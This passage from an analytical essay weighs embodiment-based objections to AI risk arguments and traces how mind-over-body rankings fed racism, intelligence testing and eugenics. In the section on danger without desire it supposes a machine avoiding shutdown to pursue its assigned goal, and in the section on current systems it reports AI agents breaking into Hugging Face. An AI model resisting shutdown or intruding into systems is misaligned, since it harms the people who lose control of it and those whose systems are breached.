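Jaeger argues that putting the algorithm in a robot makes no difference. In a cell, the code and the machinery make each other, because genes carry the instructions for enzymes, and enzymes read and copy the genes. A robot's software does not make its cameras or motors, and people have to provide the rules that connect them. Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate self-production, but expects that a machine with general intelligence, if anyone ever creates one, will come from a biology laboratory.

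Jaeger also distinguishes between small and large worlds. On this account, an algorithm operates in a small world, where someone has already defined every problem, while organisms live in a large one, where clues are scarce and misleading and the first task is to work out what matters. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, call this task relevance realization and argue that no algorithm can fully capture it. They say that an algorithm never faces the problem because nothing matters to it, and that true motivation comes from being fragile and mortal. They concede that someone could impose an outside motivation on a system so that it mimics some aspects of the inner kind. This is a large concession for the risk argument, because imitated motivation could produce much the same behaviour.

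In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) share this biological starting point but do not accept such a sharp line. They object to treating agency as a "primitive gift of life" that needs no further explanation. They also object to finding agency wherever something returns to a steady state, since that would include flames, hurricanes and thermostats. They separate four conditions. Autonomy means that a system regenerates the structures it depends on. Goal-directedness means that it acts to stay within the limits it needs to survive. Agency requires it to anticipate possible futures and adjust its behaviour to them. Open-endedness is the ability to change what counts as survival. A system may meet only some of these conditions, and López-Díaz and Gershenson want experiments to decide which. They do not think that inner purpose alone separates every organism from every possible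 machine.

The life thesis would block less of the risk argument than Jaeger believes. Steps 1 to 4 conclude that a machine's goals come from outside, which risk theorists already assume. The machine in Bostrom's story that turns the solar system into a calculator got its task from the person it kills, and the goal premise is a warning about what happens when people supply the wrong goal. Step 5 is the one that challenges the capability premise, and it relies on a definition of general intelligence. Jaeger lists seven ingredients, including autonomous goal-setting, and argues that algorithms can have only the first three: reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. A system with superhuman abilities in those three would fail Jaeger's test but could still satisfy the capability premise.

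### Substitutes for a body

David Chalmers gave an influential answer to doubts about machine intelligence in *The Singularity* (2010), a philosophical analysis of Good's intelligence explosion. He argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He counted an emulation that behaved like an intelligent person as AI, and concluded that there will be AI unless something prevents the research.

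A defender of the learning or activity thesis can object that a brain alone does not behave like a person. But the argument extends easily to muscles, skin and the room they are in, because these are also physical systems. A programmer could simulate them or connect the emulation to a robot. Chalmers accepts that thinking can reach beyond the brain. In 1998 he and the philosopher Andy Clark argued that a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks everything up in a notebook has part of his memory in the notebook. They reasoned, as functionalists, that the notebook counts as memory because it does the job of memory, and by the same reasoning anything that does the job of a body should count as a body.

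Jaeger would reply that no simulation of an organism can be complete, and that a simulated cell does not keep itself alive. A simulated storm likewise makes nothing wet. But the capability premise depends on outputs such as plans, proofs and computer code, which are real even when a simulation produces them, as a simulated player's chess moves are. Chalmers similarly argued that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was truly conscious or intelligent.

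AI companies have not emulated a brain. They have relied mostly on two cheaper substitutes, one of which is text. A language model learns from an enormous amount of writing by people who have bent their knees, burned their fingers and been told where they could not sit. Language can evidently convey some bodily knowledge. In 1978 the psychologist Gloria Marmor found that people blind from birth judged the similarity of colours much as sighted people did, although they could only have learned about colours from what others said.

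The other substitute is software that responds to an AI's actions. An AI agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again has no muscles, but it does a little of what the walking kitten did, because its actions change what it encounters next. These substitutes have made the learning thesis harder to defend in its original form. Its defenders can still say that intelligence needs bodies somewhere in its history, since people with bodies wrote the text. That seems right, but the capability premise does not require machines to have learned everything by themselves.

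### Danger without desire

Some writers hold that only a living thing could threaten humanity in the relevant way. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) cites the ecological principle that two species cannot stably share one niche, and argues that whether AI could compete with humans "depends on whether it is alive".

Viruses are a problem for this view. They have no metabolism and cannot make anything without a host cell, so on Maturana and Varela's definition they are not alive. They are also not intelligent and do not care about anything, yet smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century.

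The power-seeking premise does not require desire either. A chess program defends its king without fear, because losing the king means losing the game. Similarly, a machine with no survival instinct could avoid shutdown because staying on helps it achieve its assigned goal. This does not show that real systems would seek as much power as the risk argument requires. Thorstad doubts that they would, for reasons that do not depend on embodiment.

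Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote Brooks as saying that worry about AI risk confuses recent advances with the enormously difficult task of building "sentient volitional intelligence". Brooks's remark would be a good answer if AI risk required a machine with feelings and a will. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also address the related doubt that intelligence may be only a jumble of task-specific tricks, replying that a machine that had mastered those tricks would be dangerous anyway. This seems right, though they assert it more than they argue for it.

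Enactivists could give a better reply by making a prediction. A system with nothing at stake may not notice when it is going wrong, and so may fail in situations its designers did not foresee. That would limit what it could do, including the harm it could do deliberately. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that agency requires a system to be "invested in its own continued existence" and adds that even leading supporters of a computational view of mind deny that current language models are cognitive agents. According to the paper, those supporters say that the models lack perception directed at the world, integrated loops of action, management of goals and the ability to revise their own models of the world. The paper is mainly about consciousness, but most items on that list are abilities that tests can measure.

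### How current systems perform

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can handle. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. On METR's chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

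The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of ten hours might be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The growth is real either way, and the models achieved it without bodies. Most of the tasks involve software, though, so the result is little evidence about nursing or carpentry.

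Mathematics is an even clearer case. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, among the recent achievements of language models. Jaeger can fairly claim to have allowed for this, since the 2023 paper grants that algorithms outperform humans at intricate proofs with many steps, which are well-defined problems. But a mathematician trying to prove an old conjecture has no list of the ideas that might be relevant. Most of the work lies in finding them, which algorithms were supposed to be unable to do.

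Ordinary language creates a similar difficulty for the small-world argument. Jaeger writes that a purely syntactic system contains "no double-entendres", yet chatbots routinely explain puns. Jaeger would call this mimicry. But if the mimicry is good enough to complete the task, its difference from real understanding doesn't affect the capability premise.

The results fit the enactivist prediction better on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. An enactivist would expect this from systems to which nothing matters. A simpler explanation is that companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well in coding and mathematics but badly where nobody can quickly say what a correct answer is.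 Better training methods should narrow the gap if this explanation is right, but not if the enactivists are right.

Models also still make mistakes about things a child can see. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows coffee mugs, and the model has to say how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, over repeated attempts and close variants of each question, their average fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text.

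This is Moravec's paradox more than thirty years on, and critics who stress the body can fairly cite it. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. But two details of Kelly and colleagues' study count against the idea that a missing body makes these tasks impossible. The study kept only questions that at least one model had failed in a trial, so it exaggerates how often models fail at everyday seeing. And when the top five models had four tries at each question, they answered at least one version correctly in every group of related questions, so they have the ability but use it unreliably. *HumanSightBench* also warns that failures on its test do not establish a cause. Poor image processing or too few training examples could produce the same errors as the lack of a body.

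*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that had completed half-marathons and unpacked groceries with little preparation. Many of the newer robots use a model that turns images and instructions into movements, much as a chatbot turns prompts into words. But engineers had persistent trouble getting systems trained in simulation to behave as intended in real rooms. A humanoid might not work out, for example, that a full glass of milk will slide off a tilted table. The hardware also lagged behind the software. Robots may have improved a good deal since then, given the speed of the rest of the field. Even so, *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, repeats an earlier assessment that AI systems controlling robots or virtual bodies are weak or uncertain cases of the embodiment that animals have.

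An AI system may not need a robot body to affect the world. Jaeger expects that algorithms will depend on people to do so for the foreseeable future. But in August 2026 METR published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents, acting entirely through software, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What the evidence leaves of the three theses

The learning thesis has held up worst. Systems without bodies have learned to program, converse and prove theorems, which Dreyfus's argument implied they could not do without common sense gained through a body. It remains plausible that some skills are very hard to learn without acting in the physical world, and AI systems' visual mistakes and robots' clumsiness both fit this weaker version. It affects the means premise more than the capability premise, because a system that could code well but not do physical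 work would still need people to keep its power stations running for as long as robots remain clumsy.

The activity thesis is more plausible as an account of human beings than as a claim about all intelligence. Nothing a language model does could show that human thought is independent of human bodies, and Mitchell's evidence that human thought depends on the body is as good as it was in 2021. As a claim about all intelligence, the thesis now looks false, unless its defenders define intelligence so that proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't require any. If they do, they need another word for what the risk argument is about.

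None of these results bears on the life thesis. Jaeger's objection concerns where a machine's goals come from, not how well the machine pursues them, so a longer time horizon cannot show that a machine has goals of its own. The thesis may well be true, and if it is, it affects whether machines can deserve moral concern and who is to blame when they do damage. Jaeger insists that responsibility stays with the people who build and use the machines. But even if the thesis is true, a machine pursuing a goal that is not its own may still not stop when those people want it to.

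## How the ranking of mind over body became a ranking of races

Merleau-Ponty's organist plays without thinking about hands or feet, and the listeners don't think about them either. The psychiatrist Frantz Fanon, who grew up in Martinique and trained in France, could not count on his body going unnoticed, because white strangers looked at his skin and drew conclusions about his mind. His account of this experience connects the philosophy of embodiment with theories of race. Other scholars argue more broadly that Europeans turned an old ranking of mind over body into a ranking of peoples, and that computing inherited it.

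### Fanon on becoming an object

In *The Fact of Blackness*, Fanon (1952) describes how he moves when he wants to smoke. He stretches out his right arm for the cigarettes at the far end of the table, then leans back to reach the matches in a drawer on his left. He does this from "implicit knowledge", without working out where his arms are. Then a white child notices him and tells its mother that it is frightened. Fanon tries to laugh, but he already knows the stories behind the child's fear, about cannibals, slave ships and stupidity. His practical sense of his body collapses and is replaced by what he calls a "racial epidermal schema", an image of himself that other people have made up from the colour of his skin. He feels responsible all at once for his body, his race and his ancestors.

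The essay is a chapter of *Black Skin White Masks*. *Fanon, phenomenology, race* points out that the essay's English title is misleading, because Fanon describes a lived experience and not a fact.

Fanon is well-mannered and educated in literature and quantum theory, but white people make no exception for him. They sound surprised when they praise a Black doctor, and the doctor knows that one mistake would end his career and those of the Black doctors after him. Fanon tries to defeat prejudice with reason. Scientists concede that Black people are fully human, though some of them still warn against interracial marriage. He wins the argument in the abstract, but the people he meets treat him no differently.

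Fanon's description is more exact than the common claim that racism reduces a person to a body. He loses the body he acts with, along with any credit for having a mind, and keeps only a body for others to look at. A racist can be intensely interested in that kind of body. Fanon's essay is good evidence of what the experience is like, though it can't show how white people came to see him that way.

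### Wynter on Man and the debate at Valladolid

The Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter (2003) tries to supply that history in *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom*. She argues that every society lives by a "descriptive statement", a shared answer to what a human being is. In medieval Europe the answer was religious. People were supposed to rise from fallen flesh towards redeemed spirit, and the celibate clergy ranked above everyone else. Renaissance humanists kept the ranking but replaced spirit with reason at the top and sinful flesh with the senses at the bottom. The philosopher Pico della Mirandola placed humans between the angels and the beasts and said that they could choose to rise or sink.

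Wynter calls the figure at the top Man. She argues that the Western middle class "overrepresents" Man, meaning it mistakes its own idea of a human being for humanity itself. Engineers made a similar, smaller mistake when they tested cars with dummies modelled on an average man and assumed the results held for all drivers. People who make this mistake about humanity see anyone who lives differently as a defective human.

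In Wynter's account, ranking people by reason became politically useful because the Spanish crown needed a legal basis for seizing land in the Americas. Christian doctrine allowed a ruler to seize the lands of "enemies of Christ", people who had heard the gospel and refused it. But no apostle had reached the Americas, so the people there could not have refused the gospel. The crown's lawyers first tried a document called the Requirement. Expeditions read it aloud to people who could not understand it, demanding that they accept the Spanish king and Christianity or face attack and enslavement. The Cenú people replied that the pope must have been drunk to give away what was not his.

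The Scottish theologian John Mair offered a better excuse for Spain's claim by borrowing Aristotle's idea that some people are slaves by nature. The claim then depended on what Indigenous people supposedly were, regardless of what they had heard or refused.

In the debate at Valladolid, Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, the royal historian, argued that the Aztecs' human sacrifices proved they lacked natural reason. He wrote that Indigenous Americans were as inferior to Spaniards as children are to adults, and almost "as monkeys are to men". Bartolomé de Las Casas, a Dominican missionary, answered that people who sacrifice the innocent to save their community are reasoning from a false belief. He called the practice "an error that has its origin in natural reason itself". Las Casas had earlier proposed bringing enslaved Africans to the colonies to spare the Indigenous population, believing that their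 captors had taken them lawfully. He bitterly regretted the proposal when he learned that they had not.

Wynter dates the dispute to 1556 and says that Sepúlveda's arguments prevailed. Mahendran gives the usual date of 1550–51 and finds no clear record of a winner. Sepúlveda could not get permission to print his book on the subject in Spain. Wynter's claim is more convincing about what colonists went on to do than about the debate itself. Her account also suggests that the conquest came before the philosophical argument for it. The crown had already taken the land and wanted grounds for keeping it, so the ranking of reason over the senses was more a justification for conquest than a motive.

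Wynter argues that, from the late eighteenth century, a second version of Man replaced the first. The new standard was biological and economic, and the people at the bottom were now those whom evolution had supposedly passed over. In her account, Black people are ranked lowest, but the bottom also includes the jobless and homeless of every race.

### Dyer on spirit in a white body

In *White* (1997), the film scholar Richard Dyer studies how white people have pictured themselves in painting, photography and cinema. He finds the ideal of a spirit "that is in but not of the body", as Kuchta's review quotes him, and attributes it to Christianity, racial theory and imperialism together. Christ has a human body but rises above its appetites, and Mary bears a child without sexual desire. When Europeans came to think of themselves as white, they took this self-command to be a racial trait. White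 figures in their art often look barely physical, and Times Higher Education's *White made strange* notes that Dyer finds them "nearer the angels" and also close to death, like ghosts and vampires.

Dyer also discusses muscular heroes, who seem to contradict his theory, and the Social Science Research Council lists strongman films among his case studies. He argues that a bodybuilder's muscles come from planning and willpower, so they display a mind in control of a body. This is perceptive about bodybuilding, but it makes the theory hard to test. If a pale saint and Tarzan both count as spirit, it is not clear what picture of a white person would count against Dyer. A critic would need to show that film-makers present equally muscular Black men differently, as naturally strong and not as self-made, which somebody could check in the films.

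### Mahendran's line from body to mind

Mahendran connects these ideas to the history of computing in his Berkeley dissertation, which had Hubert Dreyfus on its committee. He argues that modern Europeans have judged people on a line from body to mind, and have seen those who appear closer to the mind end as more human. In his account, some people are kept at the body end because of their race, and the computer is a machine version of the mind end.

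Mahendran thinks of race as something that happens when people meet, before they have formed any theory about it. A police officer in Arizona looking for illegal immigrants has to guess from appearance who is foreign before checking any papers. Mahendran calls race the "mark of the mental" because he thinks people judge a stranger's capacity for reason by how the stranger looks. His plainest example is Immanuel Kant, who wrote that a man's being "quite black" was "a clear proof that what he said was stupid". Kant had a sustained interest in the subject. Mahendran cites a count showing that he taught 72 courses in anthropology or geography, against 49 in metaphysics.

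Aristotle had already used the ranking of mind over body to rank people. In the *Politics*, he compared master and slave to soul and body, but he admitted that nature often failed to give slaves and free people different bodies, so sight was not a reliable way to tell them apart. Racial theorists added the claim that skin colour was a reliable visible sign. Mahendran does not use Aristotle to make this contrast.

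In Mahendran's history, people in each period since the Middle Ages have measured themselves against a different model of thinking:

| Period | Model of thinking | What it can know | How people regard the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | God | Everything, at once and without reasoning | As a source of sin |
| Modern | Man | Things within limits, one step at a time | As an obstacle to reason |
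| Technological | The Turing machine | The infinite, without limits | As something to leave behind |

The last row is wrong about Turing machines. Their tape never runs out, but Turing's main result was that there are questions no such machine can answer. The scheme better describes what enthusiasts hope computers will make possible, such as uploading a mind to escape death, which is one of Mahendran's examples.

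Mahendran says his chief aim is "not to indict modern technology as racist". He also sets aside the questions of how the race of computing's founders affected their designs and how IBM helped the Nazis organise information about Jews. He considers both important, but he is looking for an assumption that race and computing share. His argument therefore gives no reason to suspect Turing, or anyone who worries about AI today, of racial motives.

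### Testing the argument

Put in order, the argument that connects race to computing runs roughly as follows:

1. Modern Europeans came to treat reason as what makes someone human, and the body as an obstacle to it.
2. Racial theorists ranked peoples by this standard and put Black people at the bottom, as nearly all body.
3. The theory of computation describes thinking by the same standard, as calculation apart from a body.
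4. Ideas that share an origin keep the judgements of worth that came with it.
5. So computers, and the AI that runs on them, carry on the standard by which race ranks people.

There is plenty of evidence that many influential Europeans ranked reason above the body, but Mahendran also calls the idea of the self-sufficient rational person "uniquely European", which is harder to defend. In the eleventh century the Persian philosopher Ibn Sina imagined a man whom God creates in mid-air, with his limbs not touching and nothing to see or feel. He argued that this man would still know he existed, and concluded that the self is not the body. The Samkhya school in India also separated pure consciousness from matter, although it counted the reasoning intellect as matter. Mahendran could fairly reply that Samkhya thinkers did not prize calculation as Europeans did. Still, these cases show that a society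 can rank the soul above the body without inventing race, so something else, such as conquest and plantation slavery, was needed to turn that ranking into a ranking of races.

The same philosophy could also support equality. Descartes opened the *Discourse* by saying that good sense is the most evenly distributed thing in the world, and added that many people with different customs use reason as well as the French or better. In 1673 his follower François Poulain de la Barre argued that the mind has no sex and that women should therefore have the same education as men. Dualism is likewise an argument against judging people by their skin if minds have no colour.

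There is good evidence that racial theorists, including Kant, put Black people at the body end of the line from mind to body, but racism in general does not follow this pattern. Fanon quotes Jean-Paul Sartre on a Jewish "imperialism of reason", a passionate faith that argument can unite people. Antisemites turned this supposed attachment to reason into an accusation. As students burned books in Berlin in 1933, Joseph Goebbels told them that the age of extreme Jewish intellectualism was over. The Nazis put Jews at the mind end and celebrated the athletic bodies of their own supposed race. Long before that, the German anatomist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach named white people "Caucasian" partly because he thought the people of the Caucasus were the most beautiful.

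A defender could revise the premise to say that racists claim the right balance of mind and body for themselves and accuse other groups of having too much of one or the other. This version fits the evidence better, but it abandons the idea that more mind always means more human. It also weakens the link with computers, since a machine that is all mind would then be as far from the ideal as a person who is all body.

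Critics of computing rarely mention a problem with the third premise: Turing modelled his machine on a clerk, and clerks who calculated had little prestige. In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony directed the preparation of enormous mathematical tables for the French government and gave most of the work to people who needed to know only how to add and subtract. Employers later hired women for such work, including Black women at the American aeronautics laboratory at Langley in Virginia. Turing first mechanised routine work of this kind, which few people took as a sign of superior humanity. Mahendran could answer that calculation regained its prestige when machines began to do it, but that would place the source of its prestige in the twentieth century rather than in Descartes.

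Describing thought as computation does not commit anyone to Wynter's Man either, since Wynter has done it herself. Mahendran criticizes her for borrowing an AI researcher's model of how people perceive the world, in which goals branch into smaller goals and a program can simulate the process.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because an idea can lose the purpose it began with. Babylonian astrologers recorded eclipses because they believed eclipses foretold the deaths of kings. Astronomers now use the same records to work out how much the Earth's rotation has slowed, without sharing that belief. To show that computing has kept its old ranking of people, Mahendran needs evidence about how people have designed, sold or used computers.

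Nelson (2002), in *Future Texts*, writes that the hope of technology abolishing race was "perhaps the founding fiction of the digital age", and names the telephone company MCI among its promoters. In a 1997 television advertisement, MCI promised that on the internet there was no race, only minds. The advertisement treats race as a problem that bodies have, and invites people to escape racism by hiding their bodies instead of asking others to stop judging them. Nelson adds that writers on technological progress regularly present Blackness as its opposite. This evidence supports Mahendran's contrast as a description of digital culture in the 1990s, whether or not computation itself contains a theory of race.

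Even if Mahendran's conclusion is true, it has little bearing on what machines could do, because a system could satisfy the capability premise without resembling anyone's ideal of a human. The argument is stronger against people who treat greater intelligence as greater worth and would therefore welcome a superintelligence as humanity's rightful successor.

### AI as a further version of Man

In *AI, digitalization, and the emergence of man3*, the education researchers Wang and Baker extend Wynter's history to the present. They see a third figure, "man3", emerging after Man the rational citizen and Man the product of evolution. They use a small "m" because this figure is no longer clearly a person at the centre of the world. It consists of flows of data, and AI systems assign it intelligence partly by measuring a narrow set of emotions that the systems' makers take to be universal. Wang and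 Baker argue that the body only seems to have disappeared. Judgements people once made from someone's looks can continue inside the data, where they are harder to notice.

This could happen in a school that bought software to score pupils' attention from their faces. The software would mark down a child who looks at the floor out of respect for the teacher, without anyone having to mention the child's race. The concern is serious, and a school could test it by comparing the scores with what the children had learned. The idea applies less well to the argument that AI poses an existential risk. Wang and Baker trace a shift towards an "emotion-driven superintelligence" and cite Bostrom, but a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense need not have emotions or measure anyone else's.

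In June 2026 the journal *Social Text* published a special issue on Wynter and technology. According to Duke University Press' *Sylvia Wynter and the Question of Technology* (2026), its contributors draw new methods from her work rather than only explaining it. The editors, Che Gossett and Tavia Nyong'o, concentrate on what Wynter calls "dysselection", the idea that nature has selected against certain people. In the abstract reprinted in Repeating Islands' *New Issue* (2026), they argue that this idea survives in technological systems that "automate dehumanization". They also see technology as a place for "struggle, invention, and decolonial possibility". Because their claim is about what existing systems do to people, it depends on evidence about those systems, not on whether Descartes and Turing shared an idea of the mind.

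### Katz on AI as a flexible ideology

Yarden Katz, a former AI researcher who turned against the field, argues in *Artificial Whiteness* (2020) that AI serves white supremacy by helping the armed forces and companies that pay for it. He also argues that AI resembles whiteness in form, because both are vague ideas whose meaning shifts to suit the powerful. His argument does not require race and computing to share a single doctrine. Societies have repeatedly changed their minds about who counts as white, and AI researchers have changed their picture of the mind, from a machine that processes symbols in the 1970s to a statistical engine fed by the senses around 1990. Katz calls this vagueness "a feature, not a bug". He says that when protest movements made open racism harder to defend, a new group of experts presented themselves as critics of biased AI and ended up helping to sustain mass incarceration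 in a subtler way.

Katz's emphasis on flexibility explains cases that don't fit a fixed scale from body to mind. People whose ideology justifies whatever they need can despise one group as brutes and another as intellectuals. But the comparison with whiteness is loose. Governments also stretch vague terms like "security" and "development" to suit themselves, and vagueness alone does not make those terms forms of whiteness. Researchers also had technical reasons for changing their picture of the mind, since programs built on hand-written rules kept breaking down and programs that learned from data worked better. If Katz counts even the field's critics of racism as servants of white supremacy, it is hard to see what kind of AI expert he would accept as evidence against his view.

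Katz lists the idea that computing systems rival human thought among AI's "epistemic forgeries", his term for false claims to knowledge that serve power. Rejecting that idea was reasonable in 2020, but it is no longer tenable for mathematics if language models have produced a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, as Kelly and colleagues report. Katz's question about who pays for AI and who benefits still applies if the machines are strong, and becomes more pressing.

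### Robots with bodies go to war

If the ranking of races began with Europeans ranking the mind above the body, a science that took bodies seriously might undo it. Several researchers hoped for something like this. Maturana and Varela, who described living things as self-producing, wrote that there could be no society without accepting other people, and called this acceptance love. *The Embodied Mind* ended with an appeal for concern for others. Katz examined what had become of these ideas in practice.

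He found that the American military had little trouble using them. Dreyfus wrote his first report on AI for RAND, a military consultancy. In the 1970s and 1980s the US Air Force paid him and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, to apply their ideas about skill to training pilots, and they recommended practice in a cockpit over listening to instructors. Rodney Brooks, whose early robots wandered around MIT without a plan, co-founded iRobot. The company sold the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and the PackBot, which American forces took to war in the early 2000s. Others could add to the PackBot, and some versions carried machine guns.

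Military theorists took up the vocabulary too. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, argued that no one could plan a war centrally, just as no government could plan an economy. He sent marines to train alongside Wall Street traders, hoping they would learn to decide by intuition. The analyst Andrew Ilachinski simulated battles in which red and blue troops followed simple local rules without central control. Brooks had built his robots on much the same principle. Ilachinski also wrote of "autopoietic skirmishes", borrowing Maturana and Varela's term.

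Katz's most telling example is the Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California, which the US Army created. Its staff built training rooms that looked like homes in Iraq or Afghanistan, where soldiers had to question or win over virtual people on a screen. The staff gave these characters realistic gestures, feelings and cultures. One was a local police officer whose behaviour researchers could vary along three scales: Iraqi or German, Sunni or Shia, introvert or extrovert. The characters' programs often used the older, symbol-processing kind of AI to reason and plan. The designers had combined mind, body and culture, as critics of disembodied AI had asked, and in doing so they sorted people into types that were convenient for the army.

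If the hope was that attention to the body would by itself make AI more humane, these few clear failures are enough to show that it was mistaken. They do not show that theories of embodiment lead to war in general, but Katz's argument does not depend on that claim. The American military paid for much of early computing, so military funding does not distinguish embodied robotics from other computing research. Soldiers also used PackBots to deal with roadside bombs, a use that does not involve ranking people by race.

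Fanon's essay helps to explain why the hope was misplaced. Someone can accept that all thinking depends on a body and still believe that some people's bodies are better than others. The people who stared at Fanon were paying close attention to his body. Blumenbach and the designers of the virtual police officer also paid close attention to bodies and cultures.

Katz concludes that AI would need different institutions as well as a different theory of the mind. He ends with Jack Forbes, a Native American historian who observed that he could lose his hands or his eyes and live, but would die without air, water, plants and animals, and reasoned that these are more a part of him than what people usually call his body. Forbes wrote this in a book about imperial conquest, and Katz takes it to mean that an account of embodiment has to include the land people live on and how others took it.

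## Intelligence as a scale for ranking people, and then machines

Sepúlveda and Kant ranked peoples by their capacity for reason without measuring it. Scientists in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries tried to measure it, and "intelligence" came to mean a single quantity that one person could have more of than another. Several critics argue that when AI researchers later borrowed the word, they also adopted the ranking. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) briefly traces the idea's history and asks how it affects people's hopes and fears about AI.

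### How intelligence became a number

Aristotle thought the cleverest should rule, but Cave notes that for most of the next two thousand years Europeans valued piety more than mental ability, and kings ruled by birth or divine right. Aristotle's view became useful again from the seventeenth century. Republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with what Thomas Jefferson called "a natural aristocracy", and colonisers wanted a moral defence of conquest, as the Spanish crown had in the Americas. Colonisers also took the superior technology that helped them conquer as proof of superior intellect, and used this to justify conquest.

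Skull measurement, the first sustained attempt to put numbers on this ranking, had failed by the middle of the nineteenth century. The English scientist Francis Galton then tried to study ability directly. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he counted the eminent relatives of eminent men and concluded that mental ability is inherited, although such families also pass on money and connections. He sorted people into grades above and below the average, and put Africans about two grades below the English and the ancient Athenians nearly two grades above the English. He had no test results for any of the three groups. In 1883 he coined the word "eugenics" for the improvement of human stock by breeding.

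The psychologist Charles Spearman gave the single scale a mathematical basis in 1904. He noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even ones as different as classics and music. His explanation was a general factor, g, which contributes to every task alongside an ability specific to that task:

score on test i = aᵢ × g + sᵢ

Here aᵢ is how strongly the test depends on g, and sᵢ is the specific part. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their a values. If a is 0.9 for classics and 0.7 for music, marks in the two subjects should correlate at 0.63. Spearman's school results fitted this pattern well.

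In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed that the same pattern could appear without a general factor. If the mind has many small, independent abilities and each test draws on a random sample of them, any two tests will correlate because their samples overlap. The correlations alone are not enough to distinguish Spearman's explanation from Thomson's. Under either explanation, g describes differences between people, so if everyone had identical abilities, researchers would find no g even though everyone could still think.

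The French psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first test that resembled a modern intelligence test in 1905, to find children who needed special teaching. He objected to the claim that a child's intelligence could not increase. William Stern, a German psychologist, later proposed dividing a child's "mental age" by the child's real age. Lewis Terman of Stanford, who revised Binet's test for Americans in 1916, multiplied the result by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an intelligence quotient, or IQ, of 120. Modern tests instead set the average at 100 and report how far someone is from it. A score of 130 usually means doing better than about 98% of people. Because scores rank people rather than measure an amount of intelligence, someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

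Terman expected the tests to reveal large racial differences, and he worried that people he considered inferior were having too many children. During the First World War, he and other American psychologists tested 1.75 million army recruits. One question asked whether Crisco was a medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food, which was hard to answer for anyone who hadn't shopped in America. Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results to argue in 1923 that northern Europeans were more intelligent than other Europeans, and that Black Americans ranked lowest. He later admitted that his analysis was baseless. By then, Cave writes, it had helped the eugenics movement and the campaign for stricter immigration laws, which kept out many Jews from central and eastern Europe as the Nazis gained power.

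Eugenicists wanted to use such measurements to decide who could have children. In 1912 Spearman and a colleague, Bernard Hart, imagined that a state might require a minimum level of g to vote or have children. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, whom officials had classed as feeble-minded based partly on Terman's test. California sterilised some 20,000 people against their will between 1909 and 1979, according to the philosopher Émile Torres's Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. Testers also worked under colonial rule. In South Africa, M. L. Fick compared Black and white schoolchildren and concluded that most Black children would gain little from more education. The psychologist Simon Biesheuvel replied in 1943 that such tests could not separate ability from the effects of poverty and poor schooling.

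IQ scores predict school results fairly well. But in many countries average scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain. The average scores of groups with different schooling, health and incomes are therefore poor evidence of inborn differences between them.

### Cave on hopes and fears about AI

Cave argues that people use "intelligence" to praise as well as to describe, and that they carry the praise over to AI without noticing. He does not want people to stop using the word, and he takes no side on whether the science of general intelligence is sound.

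Cave's examples include a 2014 article in which Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer" comes from human intelligence. Cave replies that people in the eighteenth century would have given more credit to hard work and thrift, and that even Galton thought achievement also took zeal and labour. The criticism matters for predictions because if ending poverty depends mostly on political will, more intelligence may not end it. Cave makes a similar complaint about Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who spoke of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, including climate change. Cave worries that this hope gives people an excuse to go on consuming as before.

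Cave also thinks the praise of intelligence keeps people out of the field. A 2015 study by Sarah-Jane Leslie and colleagues found fewer women and African Americans in disciplines that prize raw brilliance, including computer science. Cave connects this to the old association of intellect with white men, which also appears in images of white robots. The study shows a correlation, and it is more relevant to who gets to frame the risk argument than to whether the argument is right.

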